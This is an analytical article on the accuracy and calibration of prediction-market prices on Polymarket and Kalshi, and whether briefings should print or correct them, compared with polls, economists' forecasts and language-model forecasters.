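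That analysis compares the 0.025 with about 0.07 to 0.10 for Metaculus, a forecasting site where nobody bets money, and 0.15 to 0.20 for the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world politics. It calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges" because the tournament's questions were harder than typical Polymarket ones.

Even a perfect forecaster gets a bad Brier score on hard questions. If an event has a true chance *q*, someone who knows *q* exactly has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.24 for a football match with a 60% favourite and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. A platform could improve its average score by listing more contracts on things that almost certainly won't happen, even if its traders forecast no better.

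Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) cites a Polymarket score of 0.0581, twelve hours before settlement, alongside 0.18 to 0.22 for sports betting lines, without accounting for differences in how hard the questions were. Most of the gap could come from matches being closer contests than the average Polymarket question. The magazine Asterisk (2026) was more careful in its study of the two exchanges. It compared similar contracts on one platform over time, and concluded that the exchanges had too few questions in common with forecasting sites that don't use real money to be ranked against them.

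### Prices from just before the end

Prices move towards 0 or 100 as the answer becomes known, so a late enough snapshot makes any market look accurate. Two hours into a game, for example, many viewers can name the winner from the score. Bankless' *Polymarket Keeps Beating the Odds* reports that Alex McCullough, a data scientist who tracks Polymarket's record, found accuracy of around 66% a day before a game and about 94% two hours after it began.

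Another problem is that analysts usually count back from settlement, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. Suppose a contract pays out if a minister resigns by December, and the minister resigns in May. If the platform settles the contract the next day, the price "12 hours before settlement" dates from after the resignation, so it reflects news that someone reading a briefing in April didn't have.

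Comparisons of accuracy at different times before settlement can also mislead if they cover different contracts. For contracts with more than $1 million in trading, Marginal Revolution gives a score of 0.0159 a day before settlement and a worse score of 0.0256 twelve hours before. The difference seems more likely to come from different sets of contracts than from traders getting worse with more information. *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* avoids this problem by following the same events throughout, including 1,019 basketball games over their last five days and 95 election events over five months.

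### Contracts that share an event

An event group with 30 candidates contains 30 contracts but covers only one race. Suppose the favourite is at 60 cents, a rival is at 20, and the other 28 candidates share the remaining 20 cents. If the rival wins, the market's favourite has lost, yet 28 of the 30 contracts were on the right side of 50 cents, for an accuracy of 93%. The average Brier score is 0.033, which would normally be considered excellent.

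Groups like this make up most of the data. The unsigned analysis counted 108,861 settled contracts on Polymarket but only about 28,145 separate questions.

Related contracts also make results look more certain than they are. Dimitriadis and colleagues caution that the usual margins of error assume independent cases, but hundreds of contracts on one election night can all be wrong for the same reason. When Le adjusted for trades on the same event, the margins of error on Kalshi's calibration slopes became roughly 50 times wider. Because margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to having about 1/2,500 as many independent trades. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket contracts, made a similar adjustment. Its main finding of miscalibration held, but the results for two time ranges were no longer statistically significant.

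### Counting trades, contracts or days

The same prices can produce different scores depending on what counts as one forecast. Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, scored Polymarket on 25 central bank meetings. Its Brier score was 0.159 when averaged over all 1,756 daily forecasts, but 0.126 when averaged within each meeting first and then across meetings. The first method gives more weight to meetings that traders had priced for longer. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, a forecasting company that competes with prediction markets, but the counting method affects the score regardless of which forecaster does better.

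When calibration is calculated from trades, a purchase of 10,000 shares can count once or 10,000 times. In Kalshi's political contracts, Le's calibration slope was 0.33 higher on average when every share counted equally than when every trade did. Large trades happened at prices nearer 50% than the outcomes justified, and 0.15% of trades accounted for about 15% of the shares.

If every contract gets equal weight, the average mostly reflects the kind of contract the platform lists most often. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, found that 305,064 of 347,373 Kalshi contracts, or 88%, had a price between 45 and 50 cents halfway through their lives. Most were short, repeating contracts that are close to coin flips by design. An average calibration error for Kalshi therefore mainly measures those contracts and is little guide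 to the reliability of a contract on a ceasefire. Servan-Schreiber's report promotes Hypermind, a rival that uses play money, but it openly explains that Brier scores can be calculated on two scales. Some add up the errors on both "yes" and "no", which exactly doubles the result for a yes/no contract, so 0.25 on that scale is 0.125 on the scale that counts only one.

### Polymarket's 98.5%

Karvetski quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, calling it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". The company's page *How accurate is Polymarket?* leads with accuracy figures of 98.5% four hours before settlement and 90.1% a month before, along with a Brier score of 0.0627. The percentages show how often the favourite won, not whether contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time. A chart lower on the page does compare prices with payout rates.

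The four-hour figure is of little use to someone reading about an event weeks away. The one-month figure is more relevant, but it should be compared with 73.8% rather than 50%. According to the same page, 73.8% of contracts settle as "No", so a program that always answered "No" would be right that often. The market's true advantage over such a program a month out is probably smaller than the remaining 16 points. McCullough told Polymarket that long-running contracts make its record look better, because they include questions such as whether Gavin Newsom would become president in 2024, which stayed open for months after the answer was clear.

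The Brier score, where lower is better, is stronger evidence. Giving every contract a 26.2% chance, the share that settle as "Yes", would score 0.193, about three times Polymarket's 0.0627. Prices clearly contain a good deal of information beyond the base rate, but the page doesn't specify how long before settlement the scored prices were recorded, so the low score could be due in large part to late snapshots.

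An earlier version of *How accurate is Polymarket?* reported accuracy of 91.9% a month before settlement, 88.2% a day before and 95.4% four hours before. The dip at one day probably arises because the figures cover different contracts, since forecasts for the same contracts should generally improve as settlement approaches. A contract that opens on Monday and settles on Friday has no price from a month earlier, so the one-day figure probably includes many short contracts on close contests that the one-month figure leaves out. The later version reports one-day accuracy of 96.3%. The eight-point rise could reflect better forecasting, but a different mix of contracts could produce it just as easily.

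A harder test in the unsigned analysis used prices from at least a day before settlement and only stand-alone contracts priced between 10 and 90 cents. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 82%, depending on the subject. Those figures are compatible with Polymarket being well calibrated, since favourites priced at 70 cents in a calibrated market should lose 30% of the time.

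## How well prices match outcomes, by subject and by time left

Le measured how calibration differs between subjects and between early and late prices. The study covers 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Most of the trades come from Polymarket, but its trade times can be off by about three hours and it has no fixed subject categories, so the detailed results come from Kalshi.

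Le sorted about 59 million Kalshi trades by subject, time left and size, and fitted a calibration slope to each group. Le excluded trades priced below 5 cents or above 95. The table shows the slopes for all trade sizes combined. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours left | 2–7 days left | 1 week to 1 month left | Over 1 month left |
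|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every distance from the close. Sports prices needed little correction in the last week, but with more than a month left they understated the favorite's chances as much as political prices did. Weather prices were too close to 50% several days ahead and too far from it near the end. In the last hour, weather prices had a slope of 0.69, which means a 90-cent contract corresponds to an 82% chance. The day before, the same price corresponds to an 88% chance, and few readers would notice that two-point difference.

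Le also compared prices with payout rates directly, without assuming that one slope describes the whole error. Contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics, 69% in weather, and between 74% and 78% in the other four subjects.

Nobody has established why politics is different. The interest traders lose while their money is tied up can explain part of the error in long contracts, but little of the error in a contract's last week, when interest at 4% a year comes to less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Le suggests that people with strong and opposing convictions trade heavily on both sides and keep political prices near the middle. That would fit the simulations by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in which the gap between price and average belief grew as opinions spread out. For weather, Le guesses that traders overreact to the latest forecast. Researchers can't test either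 idea with the trading records, because the records don't show what traders believed.

### A 70-cent political contract

For a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closes, applying Le's slope of 1.83 gives a corrected probability of about 83%. The price implies odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33 to 1, and raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives 4.71 to 1.

The corrected figure of 83% leaves out the intercept. The intercept averaged close to zero across Le's political groups, but in individual groups it was typically about 0.2 above or below zero, and as much as 0.5. An intercept of 0.2 changes the corrected figure to 79% or 85%, depending on its sign. An intercept of 0.5 could make it as low as 74% or as high as 89%.

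A bigger problem is that the political results come from few separate events. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades cover about 850 events, many of them from the same few elections. In 2024, for example, Trump won all seven swing states, so every state contract that had him as a modest favourite paid out. His prices would seem far too low if judged by those contracts alone. A polling error in the other direction could have made the same prices look too high.

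The slopes also vary a lot within politics. For contracts on the Electoral College, they ranged from 1.53 to 2.87, depending on the time left. For contracts on what the Trump administration would do, they ranged from 0.54 to 1.64. Correcting a 70-cent price with those slopes gives a probability between 61% and 80%. A briefing is more likely to need contracts on an administration's actions than on elections, because administrations make news every week and elections are rare.

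Part of the change in slope over time comes from comparing different contracts, because many don't exist a month before they close. Le therefore repeated the analysis on 2,859 contracts that had traded in each of four periods, from over a month before the close to the last day. Political prices were still too close to 50% in all four, but the slope with one to seven days left was only 1.24. At that slope, a price of 70 cents implies a 74% chance, an adjustment about a third as large as in the original example.

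### Longshots on Kalshi

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses a smaller Kalshi sample with stricter inclusion rules. The sample covers 46,282 contracts from 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025, each open for at least a day and with at least $1,000 in trading. For each contract, the researchers recorded the last price before the close and any available prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. They counted both the "yes" and the "no" side, and about two thirds of the prices were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more.

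Prices were informative, and their average error shrank as the market's close approached, but they showed a clear favourite-longshot bias. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made a small profit.

A 60% average loss on a low-priced contract can come from a small forecasting error. If buyers of a 5-cent contract lose 60% of their stake on average, it pays out about 2% of the time, so the price is only about three percentage points too high. That difference hardly matters for a film award, but a reader may well act differently on a 5% risk of a bank failure or missile strike than on a 2% risk.

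Kalshi's records also show which trader posted each offer and waited (the "maker") and which accepted it (the "taker"). Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%, including fees. Both lost the most on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues explain this with a model in which takers hold more extreme beliefs than makers and would rather pay more than risk missing the trade. The model reproduces the pattern with only modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances.

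This is another reason for briefing software to avoid the last trade price. Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less, so the last trade in an outsider's contract is somewhat more likely to have happened at the seller's price than at the buyer's. The last trade price therefore makes the outsider's chance look slightly higher than the midpoint would.

These results differ from Le's on politics. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gap between price and outcome and found a clear favourite-longshot bias in most subjects, but in politics the slope was small and could easily have been zero. Their line implies that a 70-cent political contract has just under a 70% chance of paying out, compared with 83% from Le's slope. The two studies also differ on weather, where Bürgi and colleagues found the usual bias but Le found that prices near the close were too extreme.

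Several differences in method could explain this. Most of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues used are near 0 or 100, where even a badly calibrated price can be off by only a few cents, so a straight line fitted to them could miss a large error in the middle of the range. They also gave every recorded price the same weight, while Le's main analysis weights trades by number of shares, so a few very large trades dominate. When Le counted each trade once, the political slope with two to seven days left fell by 0.54, to about 1.29. With that slope, a 70-cent contract has a 75% chance of paying out, so more than half of the original correction depends on how much weight the largest trades get.

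### Polymarket

*The Price is (Almost) Right*, the Princeton thesis, used 1.9 million daily prices from 188,509 Polymarket contracts that settled between November 2022 and December 2025. It found an overall calibration slope of 1.11, which means prices were slightly too close to 50%. With that correction, a 70-cent price becomes a 72% forecast. The bias was in the same direction in every subject and was larger when more time was left.

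If politics is the worst-calibrated subject, an average over all subjects will understate the problem there. Le's political slopes averaged 1.45 on Polymarket and 1.61 on Kalshi over the same periods, so political prices were too cautious on both exchanges, but the timing differed. With two to seven days left, the slope was 2.08 on Polymarket, possibly because of a cluster of short contracts on the 2024 election. With more than a month left, it was 1.08 on Polymarket and 1.73 on Kalshi. After correction, a 70-cent price that far ahead would imply a probability of 71% on Polymarket and 81% on Kalshi.

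Le also cites *Exploring decentralized prediction markets*, a 2025 working paper by Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther, as one of the closest earlier studies. Like the Kalshi research, it found that Polymarket's prices are informative but have biases large enough to matter financially, and that traders differ widely.

### The last minutes of a game

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices matched outcomes almost exactly between four hours and 30 minutes before the close, but not in the last ten minutes. In those last minutes, hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out, and those in the upper half of the full price range almost always did. The calibration slope for that period was 1.62 in basketball, 2.05 in baseball and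 4.56 in hockey.

Moshrefi's explanation is that people holding losing positions late in a game pay too much for the other side as insurance. Moshrefi also allows for other causes, such as informed traders leaving or uninformed ones arriving late.

Counting back from the end of the game could produce some of the same pattern without any mistake by traders. Suppose someone buys a contract on a hockey team for 20 cents when the team is a goal down with five minutes to play. If the team fails to score, the game ends on time and the trade falls in the last-ten-minutes group. If it equalises, the game goes to overtime and the contract closes later, so the trade may fall outside that group. The group would then include the defeats but miss many of the comebacks. This should matter most in sports where comebacks prolong the game, which happens often in hockey and baseball and less often in basketball,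 and the slopes for the three sports are in that order.

Morning briefings will rarely use a price from the last ten minutes of a game, but studies that sort contracts by time left have the same problem with resignations and ceasefires, because those contracts can also close early when the event happens.

Moshrefi's paper also covers parlays, which pay only if several results all happen. If the results are independent, the fair price is the product of the individual prices, so a parlay on two 60-cent favourites should cost 36 cents. In a sample of 12,639 parlay trades over 15 days, the typical parlay of two to four games cost almost exactly this fair price, while the typical ten-game parlay cost 22% more. Parlays priced at 30 cents paid out about 24% of the time.

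These results are hard to reconcile. Many 30-cent parlays probably contain only a few games, and the typical short parlay was not overpriced relative to its parts. If the individual prices were also calibrated, those parlays should have won about 30% of the time. The shortfall may be partly due to chance, since many parlays over two weeks would have included the same favourites. The evidence for a markup is stronger for long parlays, which a program that sorts contracts by volume should leave out anyway.

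### Accurate but badly calibrated

In August 2026, Kalshi's researchers published their own study of contracts since the exchange's launch. According to Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, the study found that prices were most accurate for elections and economic indicators, and less accurate for sports and for "mentions" contracts, which pay if someone says a particular word. The overall Brier score was 0.02 just before the close and about 0.09 three months earlier. Srinivasan (2026), in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*, reports that the study covered 2.24 million contracts and that prices behaved more like probabilities as events approached.

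The late score, like Polymarket's own figures, mostly shows that people already know the answer by then. The two scores also cover different sets of contracts.

Kalshi's researchers found elections to be among the most accurate subjects, while Le found politics to be the worst calibrated. Le's scores show that both can be right. The first column of figures is the expected calibration error, in percentage points, and the next two are parts of the Brier score.

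| Subject on Kalshi | Average gap between price and payout rate | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Finance | 1.6 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Entertainment | 2.2 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.160 |
| Weather | 1.6 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.7 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.174 |
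| Sports | 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

Political markets have the best Brier score despite having the worst calibration. Poor calibration adds 0.024 to their Brier score, but their resolution is 0.084 better than that of sports markets, which more than offsets this. Perfectly correcting the calibration of political prices would improve their score from 0.119 to 0.095.

The Princeton thesis found the same order on Polymarket, using a skill score, which usually measures the fraction by which prices reduce error compared with always forecasting the base rate. Politics scored highest, at 0.565, and sports lowest, at 0.264. The same calculation on Le's Kalshi figures gives about 0.51 for politics and 0.25 for sports.

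Some elections are easy to call, while sports leagues try to produce close contests, so high resolution in political markets doesn't prove that political traders are especially skilful.

The results for weather are similarly mixed. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) combined the prices of Kalshi's contracts on different temperature ranges into a single forecast for each of seven American cities. At the end of the first hour of trading, this forecast's error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast, and it did better in six of the seven cities. This is compatible with Le's finding that weather prices are too extreme near the close, because a market can give a good central estimate of tomorrow's temperature and still overstate the chance that it will fall in one particular range.

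Pooling subjects with opposite errors can also make prices look better calibrated than they are. In Le's data, contracts priced at 75 cents paid out 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. If a sample had three political trades for every seven weather trades at that price, 75% of them would pay out and the prices would look perfectly calibrated.

The same caution applies to a widely shared paper by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026), which covers about a million settled contracts and questions on Kalshi, Polymarket and two forecasting sites that don't use real money. Tabarrok (2026) summarizes the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, saying that events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time. But the abstract he quotes also reports "systematic tendencies toward over- or underestimation in highly consequential areas". *The knowability of the future*, which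 appears to be an earlier version of the paper, concluded more boldly that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed".

### Wars, diplomacy and outbreaks

Forecasts are most useful in briefings when they cover wars, negotiations and other events with few close precedents, but there is little evidence on how well market prices predict such events. Le's six subjects do not include international affairs, and the politics category covers elections and government policy. On Polymarket, 42.5% of contracts were categorized as "Other".

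On the two exchanges, Asterisk counted 2,821 contracts that could help people monitor risks, with $3.8 billion in trading. Geopolitical risks were the largest group, and 199 of the contracts were on conflicts and settled daily or weekly. Even 199 contracts could be too few to reveal a serious bias in prices. If all of them had settled, were unrelated to each other and were spread evenly across ten price bands, each band would have about 20 contracts. If contracts at 20 cents had a true chance of 20%, luck alone could easily make anywhere from one to eight of the 20 pay out.

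The actual situation is worse because contracts on the same war tend to succeed or fail together. Daily contracts also produce a long run of "No" results during quiet periods, which are weak evidence of how traders would price a week when something happens.

Asterisk tested contracts it considered useful and found that their accuracy improved until early 2025 but has not improved since. The 5,703 settled contracts in that group covered subjects as different as interest rates, tariffs, government shutdowns and conflicts, so their overall score is weak evidence of accuracy on any one subject.

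Most of the remaining evidence is from individual cases. In June 2025, prediction markets gave a 58% chance of American strikes on Iran that week. Many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, but the strikes happened. Asterisk treats this as an example of how markets could help hold leaders to their word, and the price was more useful than a dismissal. But a 58% forecast would have looked almost as reasonable if there had been no strikes.

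By contrast, one of Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and then paid out. It was a bet that Germany would record more than 35,000 cases in a week of December 2021. One miss like this is compatible with good calibration, since about one in 33 contracts priced at 3 cents should pay out. But Asterisk reports several big misses among these contracts, which had attracted only about $8,000 each.

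Dudley and Magdaleno found that markets did worse than simple baselines at forecasting infectious disease (*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, 2026). They note that traders are self-selected and usually lack training in epidemiology. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, says in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that markets could supplement scientific forecasts but are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge.

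Bluffing by governments may be a harder problem for traders in war contracts than lack of training. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, governments routinely take steps that seem to raise or lower the risk of conflict, because manipulating that risk is part of how they bargain. A troop movement may be preparation for an attack or a bluff. Weather involves no such bluffing, so good calibration in weather markets is no reason to expect it in markets on confrontations between states.

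### Whether to correct a new price

Le has published the slopes and intercepts, so briefing software could look up the values for each contract's subject and time left and print a corrected probability. The table shows the corrected probabilities that different estimates give for a political contract priced at 70 cents. All except the last use the slope without the intercept.

| Source of the correction | Contracts | 70 cents becomes |
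|---|---|---|
| Le, counting every share | Polymarket politics, 2–7 days left | 85% |
| Le, counting every share | Kalshi politics, 2–7 days left | 83% |
| Le, counting every trade | Kalshi politics, 2–7 days left | 75% |
| Le, same contracts in every period | Kalshi politics, 1–7 days left | 74% |
| *The Price is (Almost) Right* | Polymarket, all subjects and periods | 72% |
| Bürgi and colleagues | Kalshi politics, up to 10 days left | 70% |

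The estimated corrections range from zero to 15 points, so the choice of study would matter more than most of the daily price movements a briefing reports.

The largest corrections are also suspicious because they imply such large profits. A trader who believed the 83% figure could pay 70 cents, plus a fee of about 1.5 cents, and expect to make 16% within a week. Traders who noticed this opportunity would buy until it disappeared. It might last for a while if traders don't know about it, but publishing the slopes makes that less likely. It might also last if traders doubt that the next election will resemble the last one, but that doubt is also a reason to be cautious about using the correction in a briefing.

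In the regressions by Bürgi and colleagues, the favourite-longshot bias was less than half as strong in the first four months of 2025 as in 2024. The 2025 estimate is imprecise, and the bias was also weak in 2022 before growing again, so the decline may not last. Even if it doesn't, a correction fitted to 2024 prices could have been twice as large as needed in 2025.

The November 2026 midterm elections allow a small test of Le's slopes on new data. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Polymarket's prices for four Democratic candidates on the day before the vote as 75% in Michigan, 74% in Ohio, 53% in Kansas and 43% in Iowa. All four won. Le's slope for Polymarket political contracts one to two days from the close is 1.20, which changes those prices to 79%, 78%, 54% and 42% and improves the average Brier score from 0.169 to 0.162.

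That is a small gain, and the races are not a fair sample. Good Judgment chose them because its forecasters had been more confident than Polymarket in the eventual winners, so a correction that raises favourites' probabilities was likely to help. The same party also won all four races, perhaps for the same national reasons.

In the Wisconsin Democratic primary three months earlier, however, the favourite lost. Kalshi had Hong at 95%, and Fortune reports that Polymarket deleted a post giving a 96% chance after Hong lost. Le's Kalshi slope for a political contract one to two days from the close is 1.52, which would have raised 95% to about 99% and cut the implied chance of an upset from one in 20 to about one in 90. Hong's defeat alone doesn't prove either the price or the correction wrong. But corrections of this kind are riskiest for strong favourites, where a small change in percentage points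 is a large proportional change in the chance of an upset. Polymarket's 96% was also outside the range of 5 to 95 cents from which Le estimated the slopes.

Elections, unlike ceasefires, have fixed dates and a record of similar contests. The software would first have to classify a ceasefire contract as politics or something else. Le's model did poorly at predicting the slopes for a subject missing from its data, so there is little reason to expect the figures for politics to work for wars. The software would also need the time left. Le measured time to the contract's close, but a contract that can pay early may close tomorrow or at its deadline in six months, and nobody knows which when the briefing goes out.

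A briefing is therefore better off printing the market's price than a corrected one, at least for political and international news. The one pattern most of the studies share is that low-priced contracts pay out less often than their prices imply, especially months before they close. A briefing can still reflect this in its wording. For a 4-cent contract on a coup by next summer, "below 5%" is a safer description than "a 4% chance".

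## Market prices against polls, professional forecasts and AI forecasts

A badly calibrated market price can still be the best number available, but a briefing has alternatives. It could print a survey of economists before an interest-rate decision, a polling average before an election, or a language model's estimate on almost any question.

### The same questions at the same moments

A fair test gives every forecaster the same questions, because Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are. It also collects their answers at the same time. Suppose economists answer an inflation survey on Monday, oil prices jump on Wednesday and the government publishes the inflation figure on Friday. Only Thursday's market price can reflect the jump. If that price is more accurate than the survey, the three extra days of news may be the whole reason.

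Timing is a bigger problem with language models, because a model learns from text up to a cutoff date and may remember the answer to a question that settled before then. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about questions from Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. The large commercial models at first seemed 35.8% better than small ones that users can run on their own machines. On questions that settled after every model's cutoff, the gap shrank to 8.9%.

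On those later questions, comparing the models with the market's closing price is unfair, because traders had months of news that the models lacked. Douven therefore also compared each model with the market's estimate from that model's cutoff date, and the models were still substantially less accurate.

Letting a model search the web closes the information gap, but in tests on past questions it can also reveal the answer. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give an example in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. If the question is whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, a search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that gives the outcome, even when the search is supposed to exclude recent articles. They estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the intended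 date.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. *Hindcast* (2026), a test that replays old markets, instructs its simplest forecaster to use only what people could have known the day before each market closed. But *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites evidence that such instructions don't reproduce real ignorance.

### Interest rates, inflation and unemployment

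Economic releases allow some of the best comparisons because they have fixed dates and professionals forecast each one. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices since 2022 with surveys and older financial markets. Diercks works at the US Federal Reserve, and Katz and Wright work at universities.

Each Kalshi interest-rate contract is a bet on whether the rate will be above a given level, so the researchers had to combine several prices into one forecast. In July 2025, the contract for a rate above 4% after the December meeting last traded at 40 cents, and the one for a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents. The Fed moves in quarter points and the contracts use the top of its target range, so the 18-cent difference implies a market estimate of 18% for a rate of exactly 4.25%. Repeating this for each level gives a full set of probabilities, with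 an average, a median and a most likely value.

On the day before each Fed meeting, Kalshi's median and most likely value both correctly predicted the interest rate. Forecasts from fed funds futures, which are contracts on the average interest rate over a month, were off by an average of 0.01 percentage points. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

Kalshi's advantage over futures is less impressive than it sounds, because its most likely value and a futures price are different kinds of number. The most likely value is always a rate the Fed might choose, while a futures price reflects an average of the possible rates and usually falls between them. If traders see a 96% chance of no change and a 4% chance of a quarter-point cut, the average is 0.01 percentage points below the current rate. That difference counts as an error even if the Fed makes no change, as nearly everyone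 expected. The average rate implied by Kalshi's probabilities is a closer comparison, and its error was also 0.01.

Kalshi's perfect record also depends on one meeting. In September 2024, forecasters were divided over whether the Fed would cut by a quarter point or a half. Kalshi's prices gave more weight to the half-point cut, which the Fed chose. Diercks and colleagues identify that meeting as the source of the difference, and *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Katz told Fortune much the same. The record ran from 2022 to June 2025, about 28 scheduled meetings. One quarter-point miss in that period would have given Kalshi an average error of 0.009 points, almost the same as the futures' error.

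Kalshi had no clear advantage in forecasts made further ahead. About 150 days before a meeting, its average error was very similar to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations.

For inflation and unemployment, the researchers compared Kalshi with the economists' consensus that Bloomberg collects shortly before each data release. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on the day of the release. Headline inflation covers all consumer prices, and core inflation leaves out food and energy.

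| Release | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi average | Kalshi median | Kalshi most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Kalshi did better than the economists' consensus on headline inflation and about the same on the other two. The evidence for its advantage on headline inflation is fairly weak. In the table, only Kalshi's median and most likely value beat the consensus by a statistically significant margin, and only at the looser 10% level. Counting a second measure of error, the researchers made 18 such comparisons, and three significantly favoured Kalshi. If there were no real difference, chance would produce about two. Kalshi's traders could also read the consensus before they traded, so the two forecasts weren't independent.

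Kalshi's own researchers reported a much larger advantage. In a 2025 company study described by Angelo, Kalshi's inflation forecasts had an average error 40.1% lower than the consensus forecast's between February 2023 and mid-2025. The figures from Diercks and colleagues show a reduction of 15% to 22% for headline inflation and none for core inflation. The studies cover different periods, which could explain some of the gap. But Kalshi earns money when people trade on its exchange, which gives it an interest in the larger number, so the smaller one is safer to rely on.

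Polymarket's inflation prices have a mixed record. Jia and colleagues turned them into a forecast of monthly inflation and plotted it against the Cleveland Fed's running estimate for three months. The Polymarket forecast was closer to actual inflation in December 2025 and February 2026. In January, both missed in opposite directions.

Prediction-market prices offer speed and detail on economic news more than accuracy. The New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks, while Kalshi's price for a rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors and then fell after a strong jobs report. Prediction-market prices can also describe more outcomes than futures, which reveal only the average expected cut. Before the September 2025 meeting, that average was about 0.19 percentage points, which implied a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut only if the alternative was no cut.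 A 55% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 10% chance of a half-point cut would give the same average but leave a 35% chance of no cut instead of 25%.

Kalshi's probabilities show some sign of bias. Low inflation and low unemployment happened a little more often than its prices implied. Diercks and colleagues attribute this to risk premia, meaning traders pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times, as people do for insurance.

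The day before an inflation release, a briefing therefore loses little by printing the economists' consensus instead of the market price, and readers can compare the consensus directly with the published figure. The market price is more useful in the weeks before economists answer the survey, or when news arrives too late for their answers to reflect it.

### Elections and polls

A polling average estimates a candidate's share of the vote, while a market price estimates her chance of winning. If she leads the polls 52% to 48%, her chance of winning depends on how far polls tend to miss. Suppose that at this stage of past campaigns, the error in the lead had a standard deviation of 5 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a 4-point lead means about a 79% chance of winning. A briefing that printed "polls 52%, markets 79%" would make two consistent numbers look contradictory.

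The best-known dispute over whether markets or polls forecast better concerns the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research. Some of its contracts pay according to a candidate's share of the vote, so their prices are easy to compare with polls. Berg, Nelson and Rietz, in *Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (2008), compared these prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time.

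Erikson and Wlezien argued in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* (2008) that this comparison was unfair, because a poll in June measures how people would vote in June, whereas a price in June is a forecast for November. Early leads tend to shrink, and once Erikson and Wlezien allowed for that, forecasts from polls beat the market's. They also found that prices on who would win overstated underdogs' chances, the same error that Le found in political prices on Kalshi.

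The objection is sound, but five elections on a small exchange can't settle how today's much larger markets compare. *Are betting markets better than polling in predicting political elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) found that Polymarket did better than polls in 2024, particularly in the swing states. Trump won all seven of those states, so the result is closer to one observation than to seven.

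Traders read polls, so a price usually reflects most of the information in them. The price adds the most information just after an event whose effect pollsters haven't had time to measure, such as a candidate's withdrawal. At other times a briefing can print the polling lead beside the price, as long as it labels the lead as a margin in votes and the price as a chance of winning.

### A model that has seen the price

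A program that repeats the market price will score exactly as well as the market, so it can score well without adding any information. The useful test for any model with access to prices is whether it forecasts more accurately than the price.

Alur and colleagues ran that test on 76 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters. In the AIA Forecaster, several copies of a language model search for news and make separate forecasts. Another copy investigates where they disagree, and a formula then moves the result away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

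| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Best overall model in an earlier study, shown the price | 0.109 |
| Model without search, shown the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
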